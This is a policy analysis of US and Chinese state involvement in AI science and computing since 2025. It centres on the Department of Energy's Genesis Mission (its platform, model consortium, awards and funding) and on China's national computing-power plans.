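# State-led AI science and computing programs in the United States and China since 2025

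## What would count as state sponsorship of frontier AI, and what did each country do before 2025?

Since 2025, the US and Chinese governments have both taken a larger part in AI research and the computing behind it. The main American program is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs through its 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that committed no money (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). China has a national network of data centers, several state investment funds, and public research institutes that train their own models, but no single program equivalent to the Genesis Mission.

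Both governments present these efforts as help for science and industry, but it is harder to tell whether either is moving toward paying for, owning or building frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. At the end of 2024, private companies built nearly all such models in both countries. Judging any movement since then requires a scale for measuring state involvement and a starting point for each country. It also requires care with the exaflop, the unit governments use to advertise their machines' computing speed.

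### Compute and the exaflop

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. A language model is, at bottom, a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training a computer feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment of a word (a token), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the dimensions of the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024:

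6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision AI training uses, and sustains perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need about 2,900 years to finish the example above, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips in one place. The largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households use. At the same 40%, Colossus could finish the example in a little over five days. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

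An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. A figure in exaflops means little without the numerical precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Simulations of climate or nuclear explosions generally need 64 bits, because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so developers train them mostly at 16 bits and sometimes at 8. Low-precision arithmetic needs less circuitry and memory traffic, and AI chips do far more of it per second than 64-bit arithmetic.

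The performance rating of El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, varies widely with the test used. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* reported three scores. El Capitan reached 1.742 exaflops on Linpack, a test that solves an enormous system of linear equations in 64-bit numbers. It reached 16.7 exaflops on a mixed-precision variant of Linpack. On a test that strains the memory, it reached 17.41 petaflops, a hundredth of its Linpack score. Its theoretical 16-bit peak is higher than all three. Pilz and colleagues rate El Capitan at 22% of Colossus, whose 16-bit peak is about 200 exaflops, which implies about 44 exaflops for El Capitan.

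A Linpack ranking is a poor guide to who can train the largest models. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack scores, but Pilz and colleagues found that Eagle, which has AI chips while Fugaku has none, is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place from El Capitan with 2.198 exaflops in the *June 2026* (2026) edition of TOP500's twice-yearly supercomputer ranking. That Linpack score is a real achievement in scientific computing, but it does not put China ahead in AI training.

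### Five degrees of involvement

Governments can involve themselves in AI to very different depths. The table orders them from the lightest to the deepest.

| Degree | Example | Evidence that would place a program here |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules and granting permits | Since 2023 China's internet regulator has made companies register chatbots before opening them to the public | Laws, licenses, export rules, or permits for land and power, with no public money going to the developer |
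| Buying services | In 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to US federal agencies for a dollar per agency for a year | Contracts for a product that the company also sells to others |
| Supplying shared computing and data | The US National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers time on public and donated machines | Open application rules and allocation records that show many users |
| Funding or part-owning developers | A government fund buys shares in a company that trains frontier models | Share registers, grant or loan agreements, company filings that name a state investor |
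| Commissioning or building a frontier model | An Abu Dhabi government institute trained Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open models of 2023 | A budget line or contract for the training run, a state specification for the model, or state control of the finished model |

A state counts here as a direct sponsor only if it funds or part-owns a developer, or commissions or builds a frontier model. The scale measures how closely public money and public orders are tied to the model, not the state's power over it. A regulator that can block a release may well have more influence over a company than a state fund that owns 5% of its shares.

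Real programs will fit more than one of these rows. A purchase becomes partly funding when the government pays a company to train a new model, so the distinction depends on what the contract requires the company to deliver. Similarly, a public supercomputer that any researcher can apply to use is shared infrastructure, but reserving it for one developer's training run would amount to a subsidy, even if the developer received no money.

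A national laboratory may train a scientific foundation model, a large model that learns from the data of one scientific field and adapts to many tasks in it. That is state model-building, but it falls short of direct sponsorship because the model is not a general-purpose frontier model. A state may also own much of the chip industry but no part of the companies that train models. Its money then reaches frontier AI only through the supply of hardware, which seems too indirect to count. Both judgments are debatable, and a government could cross either line gradually. Announcements are weak evidence for any row until money or machines follow, as the American record before 2025 shows.

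### The United States at the end of 2024

The Energy Department's laboratories held an obvious lead in conventional supercomputing. TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) listed three exascale machines (those that exceed one exaflop on the Linpack benchmark), all at Energy Department sites: El Capitan, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois. However, the ranking is incomplete because entry is voluntary. Cloud companies have little reason to tie up an AI cluster for a benchmark, and Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions.

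In AI computing, companies had already overtaken government laboratories. The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was another Oak Ridge machine, Summit. By March 2025 the best public system, El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the capacity of Colossus. Across the roughly 500 systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Money probably explains most of the difference. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the cost of Colossus's hardware. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the exact shares are uncertain. The shift toward companies is fairly certain, because governments publicize their machines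 more readily than companies do, and any bias in the sample should understate it.

The US government had two responses. One was the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in January 2024 for academics who could not afford computing on this scale. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* announced the pilot, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners, and described it as a proof of concept for a larger resource. Its four branches covered open research, research on sensitive data under the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, software, and teaching. Researchers applied through a portal for time on university supercomputers such as Delta and Frontera, both named in NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

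The companies provided much of what the pilot offered, contributing computing credits, model access or staff time instead of cash. The news site FedScoop listed the government's Summit supercomputer among the contributions, alongside access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million in computing time, and the organizers hoped to eventually support up to 400 projects. That $24 million is about a third of one percent of what the hardware in Colossus cost. The pilot belongs in the category of shared computing and data. If anything, it was the reverse of state sponsorship, because frontier developers lent their products to a public program.

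The other response was more ambitious but had less backing. In May 2024 the Energy Department announced Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), a plan to train AI models on the laboratories' scientific data. AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reports an outline by Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne and helped design the plan. Stevens listed 11 possible models, covering subjects from particle physics to the electric grid, each of which would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate. Under his outline, the department would have to hire some 2,000 staff, convert its archives into training data, and prepare to serve around 200,000 researchers a day. Training could "completely consume" the Frontier and Aurora supercomputers, so other scientists would need new machines.

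Stevens argued for a government program because companies had no commercial reason to do this work. AI firms had told the planners that they were interested in science but could not afford to train on data at the scale the department produces. His argument supported building specialized models that the market would neglect, and it left general-purpose frontier models to the companies. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill to authorize FASST, went further. It called the department's datasets a "unique asset to rapidly develop frontier AI models," and its original text would have directed the department to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security within three years. If funded, such a program could have come close to the state building a frontier model.

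FASST never received the funding proposed for it. The 2023 executive order that gave the Department of Energy its mandate for such work let it use only existing appropriations. In July 2024, Dabbs (2024) reported in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the plan depended on Congress for its money. The Senate bill as introduced would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. In November a committee sent a rewritten bill to the full Senate, and that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it. The department's own request for all its AI projects in fiscal 2025 was far smaller, at $455 million, which was 53% more than it spent in 2023. In September the Department of Energy (2024) announced $68 million for 11 research projects on AI for science. FASST did not outlast the Biden administration, though Hendrix,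 of the policy site Tech Policy Press, saw a resemblance to it in the later Genesis order, which also connects laboratories, supercomputers and data.

### China at the end of 2024

China's central government had focused on the location and amount of computing capacity. Its East Data, West Computing project, which began in 2022, designated eight regions as hubs for large data centers. Four are around the main centers of demand: Beijing, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have cheaper land and power. The government wanted to move suitable computing work from the crowded east to the energy-rich west.

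In October 2023, the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set national targets of 220 exaflops for 2023, 260 for 2024 and 300 for 2025. The share of intelligent computing, the official Chinese term for capacity built on AI chips, was to rise from 25% to 35% over the same period. These targets imply that AI capacity would grow from 55 to 105 exaflops, making up 50 of the 80 exaflops that the country planned to add after 2023. The number of intelligent computing centers was to grow from 30 to 50. The planners also wanted a stronger case for new projects in areas where existing data centers were less than half full, evidently because they worried about waste.

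The plan combines general-purpose computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing into one total without giving the numerical precision for any of them. The 200 exaflops of Colossus, owned by one American company, would be about twice the AI capacity that China wanted for the whole country only if the ministry measured its 105 exaflops at 16 bits. If it measured them at 32, the same chips could do several times as much at 16. The plan also does not separate computing by owner, and it calls for money from private investors and local governments as well as national funds. The 300 exaflops are therefore a goal for the whole economy and do not show how much computing the state itself would control.

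In December 2023, the new National Data Administration and four other authorities issued a further plan to put more than 60% of the country's new computing power in the hubs by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). Cai's *China’s new data agency plans fast track to powerful national computing network* reported that the agency promised to join regional computing centers in one network and increase capacity by half by 2025. On the scale above, this is shared computing with considerable planning and permitting.

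State ownership had gone furthest in semiconductors. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase in 2014 and about 204 billion for its second in 2019. It bought stakes in companies that supply chips, such as SMIC, which manufactures processors, and YMTC, which makes memory. These investments had not closed the gap in AI computing by early 2025, when Pilz and colleagues placed about 75% of the performance in their dataset in the United States and about 15% in China. They attribute part of China's difficulty to American export controls, which kept out the best AI chips and restricted access to the machinery for making them.

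Before 2025, private firms developed the leading Chinese models with private money. Alibaba trained its Qwen models as part of its cloud business. DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024, was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, about a hundredth of the number in Colossus. Direct state sponsorship existed but was marginal. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, trained the very large Wu Dao 2.0 model in 2021, and by 2024 local government funds had begun investing in model start-ups such as Zhipu and Baichuan.

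## What is the Genesis Mission, and how is its platform meant to work?

The Genesis Mission revives much of the FASST plan for AI in science, this time backed by a presidential order. Its main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, data, models and experimental equipment in one system. By October 2026 the Department of Energy had demonstrated parts of the platform and selected 297 research projects. The laboratories are training specialized models but rely on private companies' models for general reasoning.

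### The executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The program's narrower stated purpose is to use the government's scientific datasets to train scientific foundation models and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls other software to carry out the steps, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The order does not call for a general-purpose frontier model, though its promise of "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" is broad enough to allow one.

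The order makes the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, responsible for the platform and for the program's work inside the department. It gives the President's science adviser "general leadership" and the job of coordinating the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, runs the program as its director.

The platform must provide six things:

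- computing power for simulation and for training and running large models, on the laboratories' supercomputers and in secure commercial clouds
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows
- computational tools such as predictive models, simulations and design optimizers
- foundation models for individual scientific fields
- secure access to open, federal and proprietary datasets, and to synthetic data from simulations
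- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct

The order also sets a timetable.

| Deadline | Date | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | A list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | An inventory of available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | A first set of data and models, and a plan for adding datasets from other agencies, universities and companies |
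| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | A review of robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | An attempt to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge |
| One year | November 24, 2026 | A first annual report to the President |

The department seems to have roughly met the early deadlines. By March it had a list of 26 challenges and had named 17 computing centers, networks and data systems as the platform's first partners, according to its slides for applicants, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* In early April, the department's *What is ModCon?* (2026) listed eight data catalogs and more than 330 "cards", which are short standard descriptions of available models and agents. There is less public evidence of the review of robotic laboratories, although the department had already funded 14 projects in robotics and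 automation, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The two most important deadlines, in August and November, are harder to judge without knowing what the platform consists of.

### The American Science Cloud

Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, says in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* that supercomputers, datasets and AI models sit at different laboratories. To train a model on one laboratory's data with another's supercomputer, a scientist typically needs accounts at both, a way to move the data, and code that runs on that supercomputer. The American Science Cloud, which Oak Ridge leads, should remove most of that work.

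It connects the laboratories' own machines through a common layer of software and, despite the name, is not a new data center. The lowest layer is hardware: the supercomputing centers, smaller laboratory systems, commercial clouds, and the Energy Sciences Network that links them. The layer above has containers, which package a program so that it runs on different machines, shared storage connections, and secure enclaves for sensitive data.

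Scientists mainly use the services on top of this. Data services keep a catalog, clean up datasets and move them between sites. Others handle heavy computing, including simulation, training and inference (running a finished model). Model services offer a catalog and tools for fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a particular kind of data). An agent framework assigns work to agents, connects them to reasoning models, and records what they do so that operators can intervene. Access control for all these services verifies each user's identity, limits what the user can reach, and counts the work against an allocation of computing time.

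The department demonstrated a version of this at a summit in Washington on July 22, 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a single sign-on, which lets people from any partner institution log in with their own institution's credentials, and a Model Access Gateway, where users pick an AI model, generate a key and start work without a separate purchase. Tourassi said the sign-on had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, which is plausible because the 17 laboratories mostly have different contractors.

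Much of the rest was unfinished. In July the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* page said science teams were using "early prototypes" of the services and described what the platform would do "once deployed". It also mentioned a longer-term idea for a national computing and AI reserve with spare capacity for emergencies.

The platform's plans most exceed its demonstrated capacity in running large models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April, promises to host frontier-scale models and serve "trillions of tokens per minute" to the department's scientists, on both open and classified systems. The same month, the department reported a test in which its agent software put 1.4 billion tokens through Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, in 35 minutes, using 2,048 of the roughly 10,600 nodes in Argonne's Aurora supercomputer.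 That is 40 million tokens per minute, and even one trillion would be 25,000 times as many. The test may not have reached the machine's maximum speed, but tuning could hardly make up the difference. The department would need much more hardware or would have to send most of the work to companies' clouds.

### The model consortium and its "AI Self Improvement" team

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, develops the AI methods and tools that the science cloud delivers to users. It began with $30 million for Argonne, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). Its director is Rick Stevens, who had outlined the FASST models two years earlier. The consortium draws on all 17 laboratories, as well as companies and universities.

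ModCon has four core teams. One sets standards for data, one collects good practice in using AI for research, and one handles partnerships and intellectual property. The fourth writes shared AI software and has groups working on agents, data preparation, evaluation, safety and security, models that combine text with images and other data, and self-improvement.

Data preparation will probably determine how much of the platform is useful. Instruments and simulations produce files in many formats, often without a record of what each column means. The data group is building agents that add descriptions to these files and convert them into formats that training programs can load directly. Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that a "huge amount of effort" on datasets still lay ahead.

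ModCon's "AI Self Improvement" team, led by Ana Gainaru of Oak Ridge, writes software called APEIRON that keeps specialized scientific models up to date. This work is much less dramatic than the team's name suggests, because in discussions of AI risk, self-improvement usually means an AI system designing a more capable successor, which then designs a better one.

Suppose a model that predicts the intensity of an accelerator's pulses was trained on last year's measurements. Operators have since changed some settings, so its predictions are slowly getting worse, a problem engineers call drift. APEIRON monitors the workflow and detects drift by comparing new data and results with the values expected from the model. It then triggers further training on the new data and continues to monitor the model's performance. In April, the basic framework existed and scientists could connect to it, but the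 team was still working on large-scale deployment.

This is automated maintenance, which can restore a model's accuracy in its own field or extend the model to new conditions. The published description does not include the software inventing new kinds of model or improving a general-purpose one. The weakness of this process is that if a faulty sensor causes the apparent drift, retraining will train the model on the sensor's errors.

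### One project from question to result

The best-documented example is the work of the Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team (MOAT) on the challenge of making accelerators more adaptive and autonomous. In March 2026 the team demonstrated a four-stage loop, which the Department of Energy describes as study, plan, test and assess.

A physicist makes a request in ordinary language, such as for the design of a component. Software searches a collection of technical documents and gives the relevant ones to a language model, so that the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. The model writes a plan that includes calls to simulation programs. It makes these calls through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. The simulation returns a result, such as a computer-aided design file with the geometry of a part. The process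 repeats under human oversight until the result is good enough.

The system takes a question and a body of documents and produces a design that a conventional simulation has tested. The language model chooses what to calculate, which takes up much of the time when people do this work by hand, and the simulation calculates the physics. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), a paper on what physicists want from the science cloud, proposes the same arrangement, in which an agent could call a supercomputer simulation as easily as a function in the Python programming language.

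The simulation will show if a part does not work, but a person has to notice if the model misread the request or relied on an outdated document. ModCon's evaluation group is building a more systematic check, in which a model or agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, software records its scores and errors, and subject experts review the results before they go on a leaderboard. AI will also do some of the checking. One technique ModCon found in the March demonstrations was using one language model to judge another's output.

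Other teams are training new models instead of connecting existing ones to tools. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* page describes Fusion-FM as a single pre-trained model meant to shorten design and engineering studies for fusion devices that confine hot gas with magnets. A grid team plans a foundation model trained on large amounts of power-system data, for planning and operating the network. PROMETHEUS, a partnership with companies, aims to design, manufacture and operate nuclear reactors "with minimal human intervention". Argonne does not state what data each model takes in or who must approve its output, details that are especially important for a reactor.

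### The August and November deadlines

The order does not define "initial operating capability". It requires the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" one for at least one challenge, if funding is available. In February, FedScoop reported that the department planned to unveil a minimum viable product (the simplest version that people can use) later in the year.

The July summit came 30 days before the deadline. Its main event was a demonstration of the platform, a pre-recorded video shown after several delays, and FedScoop reported that some of the audience was slightly let down. Brian Spears, the program's technical director, told the audience that "we have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." But the director of the Savannah River laboratory talked about looking forward to using the platform "as it emerges", and the director of the Jefferson laboratory, whose staff had built components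 of the platform, said he was seeing it for the first time. FedScoop's report does not use the term "initial operating capability".

On a lenient reading, the department met the requirement. MOAT demonstrated a complete workflow for one of the challenges in March, and the department showed a working entry point in July. A stricter reading would require outside scientists to be working on a challenge through the integrated platform by August 21, and the public evidence does not establish that they were. The department would probably defend the lenient reading, since the order required so little.

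The annual report should cover the platform's status, its users, partnerships and "measurable scientific advances". It goes to the President through the science adviser and the budget director, and the order does not require it to be published. The Department of Energy's list of Genesis documents did not include the report on October 25, a month before it was due. It is not publicly known whether Wright has since submitted one.

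### Challenges and awards

The 26 challenges range from practical engineering to basic physics. Some have numerical targets. For example, the Department of Energy wants AI to make power grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%. Another challenge is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research into a secure, searchable database. Others, such as unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos", have no obvious endpoint.

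In March the department invited teams to apply for $293 million. The competition covered 17 of the challenges, plus four topics that support the platform, such as cybersecurity and modernizing scientific code. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, is handling the security-focused challenges separately.

A Phase I award gives a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to build one AI-assisted research workflow and measure whether AI gives it a real advantage. After six months, or nine with an extension, the department makes a go/no-go decision. To pass, a team needs a quantitative assessment of whether its approach is on course for a transformative capability. A Phase II award gives a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams already able to meet the Phase I goals could apply for Phase II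 directly.

This design is sensible because it makes teams produce evidence before they receive most of the money. The timing looks awkward, however, because Phase I winners may have to write their Phase II proposals before the six-month decision. The original deadline for those proposals was December 17, 2026, less than five months after the department announced its selections, though the department said the date could change with the start of the awards.

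The department received thousands of applications, which it called the largest response to a funding opportunity in its history. On July 22 it selected 278 projects, most of them Phase I. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Companies are far more prominent as partners, making up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than any other group. The largest project, a three-year nuclear energy effort, will get $60 million, four times the advertised maximum for Phase II. The department selected all of these projects for negotiation and could still withdraw the selections.

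In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects and gave a first-year total of 297, although the two announcements add up to 296. "Super Intelligence" in the title means AI, not specifically machines that surpass human minds. The administration had told agencies in September to use the term that way, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. The projects are conventional scientific work, such as a digital replica of a fusion device, better predictions of enzyme structure, and faster calculations in particle physics.

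At least two of the 12 grew out of ModCon's first teams. One designs microchips for extreme environments, and the other continues MOAT under Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. MOAT's new goal is a shared platform to "autonomously run and design particle accelerators", which would give people a smaller role than they had in the March loop.

### The spread to other agencies

The program began inside the Energy Department, although the order allowed other agencies to participate. Participating agencies are to use the platform for research on the shared challenges and contribute their own data where the law permits. In July 2026 the White House announced that more than 15 agencies were contributing to new challenges (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). NASA joined on the day of the summit (NASA, 2026).

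The subject matter has also broadened. In March the Department of Energy grouped its challenges under energy, discovery science and national security. By September the department's updated page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), showed five themes, including health. A separate program within Genesis now covers quantum computing. On the weapons side, in June NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a test vehicle for flight experiments that it developed with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing.

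A consortium for outside organizations has also grown, from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November, Wilkinson reported. Members mostly get access to working groups and partners. None of this gives the Energy Department authority over other agencies' research. Under the order, the science adviser coordinates the agencies "to the extent permitted by law", and each agency still depends on Congress for funding.

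### Whose models does Genesis use?

The Genesis Mission builds its agents "atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy. The laboratories tune some of those models for their own purposes and also train foundation models and other predictors for fields such as materials, chemistry, physics and biology.

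When ModCon asked its teams where they most needed AI, surrogates ranked first, named by seven teams. A surrogate is a model that learns to imitate a slow simulation, so a scientist can try thousands of designs in the time one used to take. Surrogates can be valuable even if they are much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Argonne's descriptions of 13 teams give no parameter counts, so the size of the laboratories' new models is mostly unknown. Their purposes are clear, though, and none of the 13 teams is building a general-purpose model.

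The mission's everyday tools include companies' products. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page offers a library of "Genesis Skills", instructions that teach Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to perform scientific tasks. The data preparation software works with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or open alternatives. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* page describes a service that runs a range of language models on Argonne's own machines. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, would provide models at the national laboratories.

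ModCon's planners are aware of the dependence. They write the skills to an open standard so that other AI tools can use them, and they list "vendor-independent agents" among the things the market is unlikely to supply. Stevens made a similar argument for FASST.

Argonne had earlier tried to train its own large language model for science. In 2023 Intel, which built Aurora with the laboratory, announced plans for science models of up to a trillion parameters, and the project became known as AuroraGPT. The first model Argonne trained under that name had about 7 billion parameters. AuroraGPT is not among the 13 teams listed on Argonne's Genesis page.

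The infrastructure team's plans still extend to a trillion parameters, and include a method for training models from several hundred billion parameters up to that size. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would require 9 × 10²⁵ operations. El Capitan could do that in about two months at 40% of its estimated 16-bit peak, if the weapons program gave it up for that long. The laboratories therefore have the technical capacity to train a very large model, but it would not be a frontier model. The run would use two and a half times the compute of the 2024 Llama example, while the compute used to train notable models has been growing four- to fivefold every year.

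Of the Genesis Mission's scientific tools, Genesis-Science-1 comes closest to a general model and is meant to work across many fields. The Department of Energy and Arcee AI, a small American developer, announced it in July 2026 as the first of a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, it will train in "workbenches" that reproduce real research conditions, with old Fortran code, conflicting logs and half-finished simulations. To succeed, it must carry a task from plan to report, recover when tools fail, and leave a record that another scientist can inspect. People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources.

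A laboratory may need to run a model on a classified network, or keep one version unchanged for years so that others can reproduce a result. A company can withdraw or alter a model that it offers only over the internet. If the weights are open, the laboratory can keep and run its own copy, but this doesn't make the model as capable as the best closed ones.

According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing, curates the data, and trains and releases the model. The laboratories supply reviewed scientific material, define the tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. The announcement does not give the model's size. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, but it is a sparse mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token and so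 needs much less computing than a model of the same size that uses them all.

The state is more involved in Genesis-Science-1 than it would be if it were only buying a service, because the government is helping to specify a new model and contributing material to train it. This still falls short of direct sponsorship, because Arcee is responsible for securing the computing and the model is meant for scientific work and does not appear to be at the frontier. That judgment could change if the department started paying for the training runs, or if later models in the family became general-purpose systems that rival the best commercial ones.

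## Who pays for Genesis and its supercomputers, and who gets to use them?

Existing research budgets have paid for most of the Genesis Mission so far. The administration asked Congress for another $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, but neither chamber has agreed to the request. Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models. Several of the new supercomputers depend on an arrangement in which companies share the cost and the computing time, but the Department of Energy has not published the terms.

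### The announced sums

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the administration announced four sums for Genesis. Adding them would be misleading because they cover different years, may overlap, and mix cash with donated services.

| Announcement | Sum | Source of the money | How much is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, first awards | $320 million | Energy Department research budgets and the July 2025 budget law | A minority |
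| March 2026, research competition | $293 million | Mostly Energy Department research budgets | Probably little |
| July 2026, federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Budgets of more than 15 agencies, partly for 2027 | Unclear |
| July 2026, outside partners | More than $800 million | Companies, nonprofits and philanthropies | New to the program, but largely in-kind |

The $320 million partly funded old programs under a new name. Zhang described it as a combination of new initiatives and previously planned work, since the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before President Trump took office. The clearly new parts were $40 million for the American Science Cloud and $30 million for ModCon. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the program, lists two older items in the same package, $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running program that pairs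 scientists with computing experts, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego. Together, these older items received more than the cloud and ModCon.

Congress added some of the money in the budget law of July 2025, four months before Genesis existed. The law gave the department $150 million for AI models in science, mainly to clean up data, and gave the weapons agency, NNSA, another $115 million for AI. The think tank IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* attributes most of the $320 million and the $293 million to the department's regular appropriations and to research funds that the laboratories direct themselves. The $150 million for civilian science could cover at most a quarter of those two sums combined.

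As Lockwood understands it, the department took the $293 million from its program offices' research budgets, "recolored" it as Genesis money, and is making the same offices compete to win it back. He does not document the transfers, but IFP, which is friendlier to the program, gives a similar account of where the money came from. Gil also said in July that more than $250 million for the research awards came from the department's own budget, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

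Relabeling money can still change what scientists do. Genesis awards fund only work that uses AI. According to Lockwood, a team also effectively needs an industrial partner that will sign a binding commitment, whereas earlier competitions asked only for a letter of support. A physicist whose work does not suit AI, or does not interest a company, may therefore lose funding even if the total for physics stays the same.

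The largest sum is the hardest to interpret, because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities among the agencies' contributions without breaking down the total by agency or year. The Defense Department told the July summit that it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from 2027. NASA's administrator estimated his agency's share at over $100 million in the next few years. Together these come to about $1.6 billion, a third of the announced total, and most of that depends on decisions about the 2027 budget. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the announcement as part of an effort to reshape federal science spending. That is probably right, because the agencies appear to be redirecting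 existing research programs toward Genesis more than adding to them.

### What the partners contribute

The Department of Energy (2026) described the $800 million as computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding, but did not say how much was cash. AIP reported that Google contributed $40 million, or 5% of the total, in cloud credits and AI tokens, meaning prepaid use of its models. Wilkinson reported that the partners' commitments had reached $2.5 billion by late November.

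In-kind contributions such as credits are useful to a laboratory that needs to run a commercial model, but they are worth less than the same amount in cash. Credits tie the scientist to the donor's products and cannot pay for staff or a new instrument. They may also cost the donor much less than their stated value, particularly if the donor has spare capacity. The department has not explained how it values them.

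IFP reports that at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums of understanding by mid-2026, and that consortium members can expect to benefit in return from the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. On the scale of state involvement, this arrangement is mostly shared computing and data, with companies supplying much of the computing. It resembles the NAIRR pilot but is far larger.

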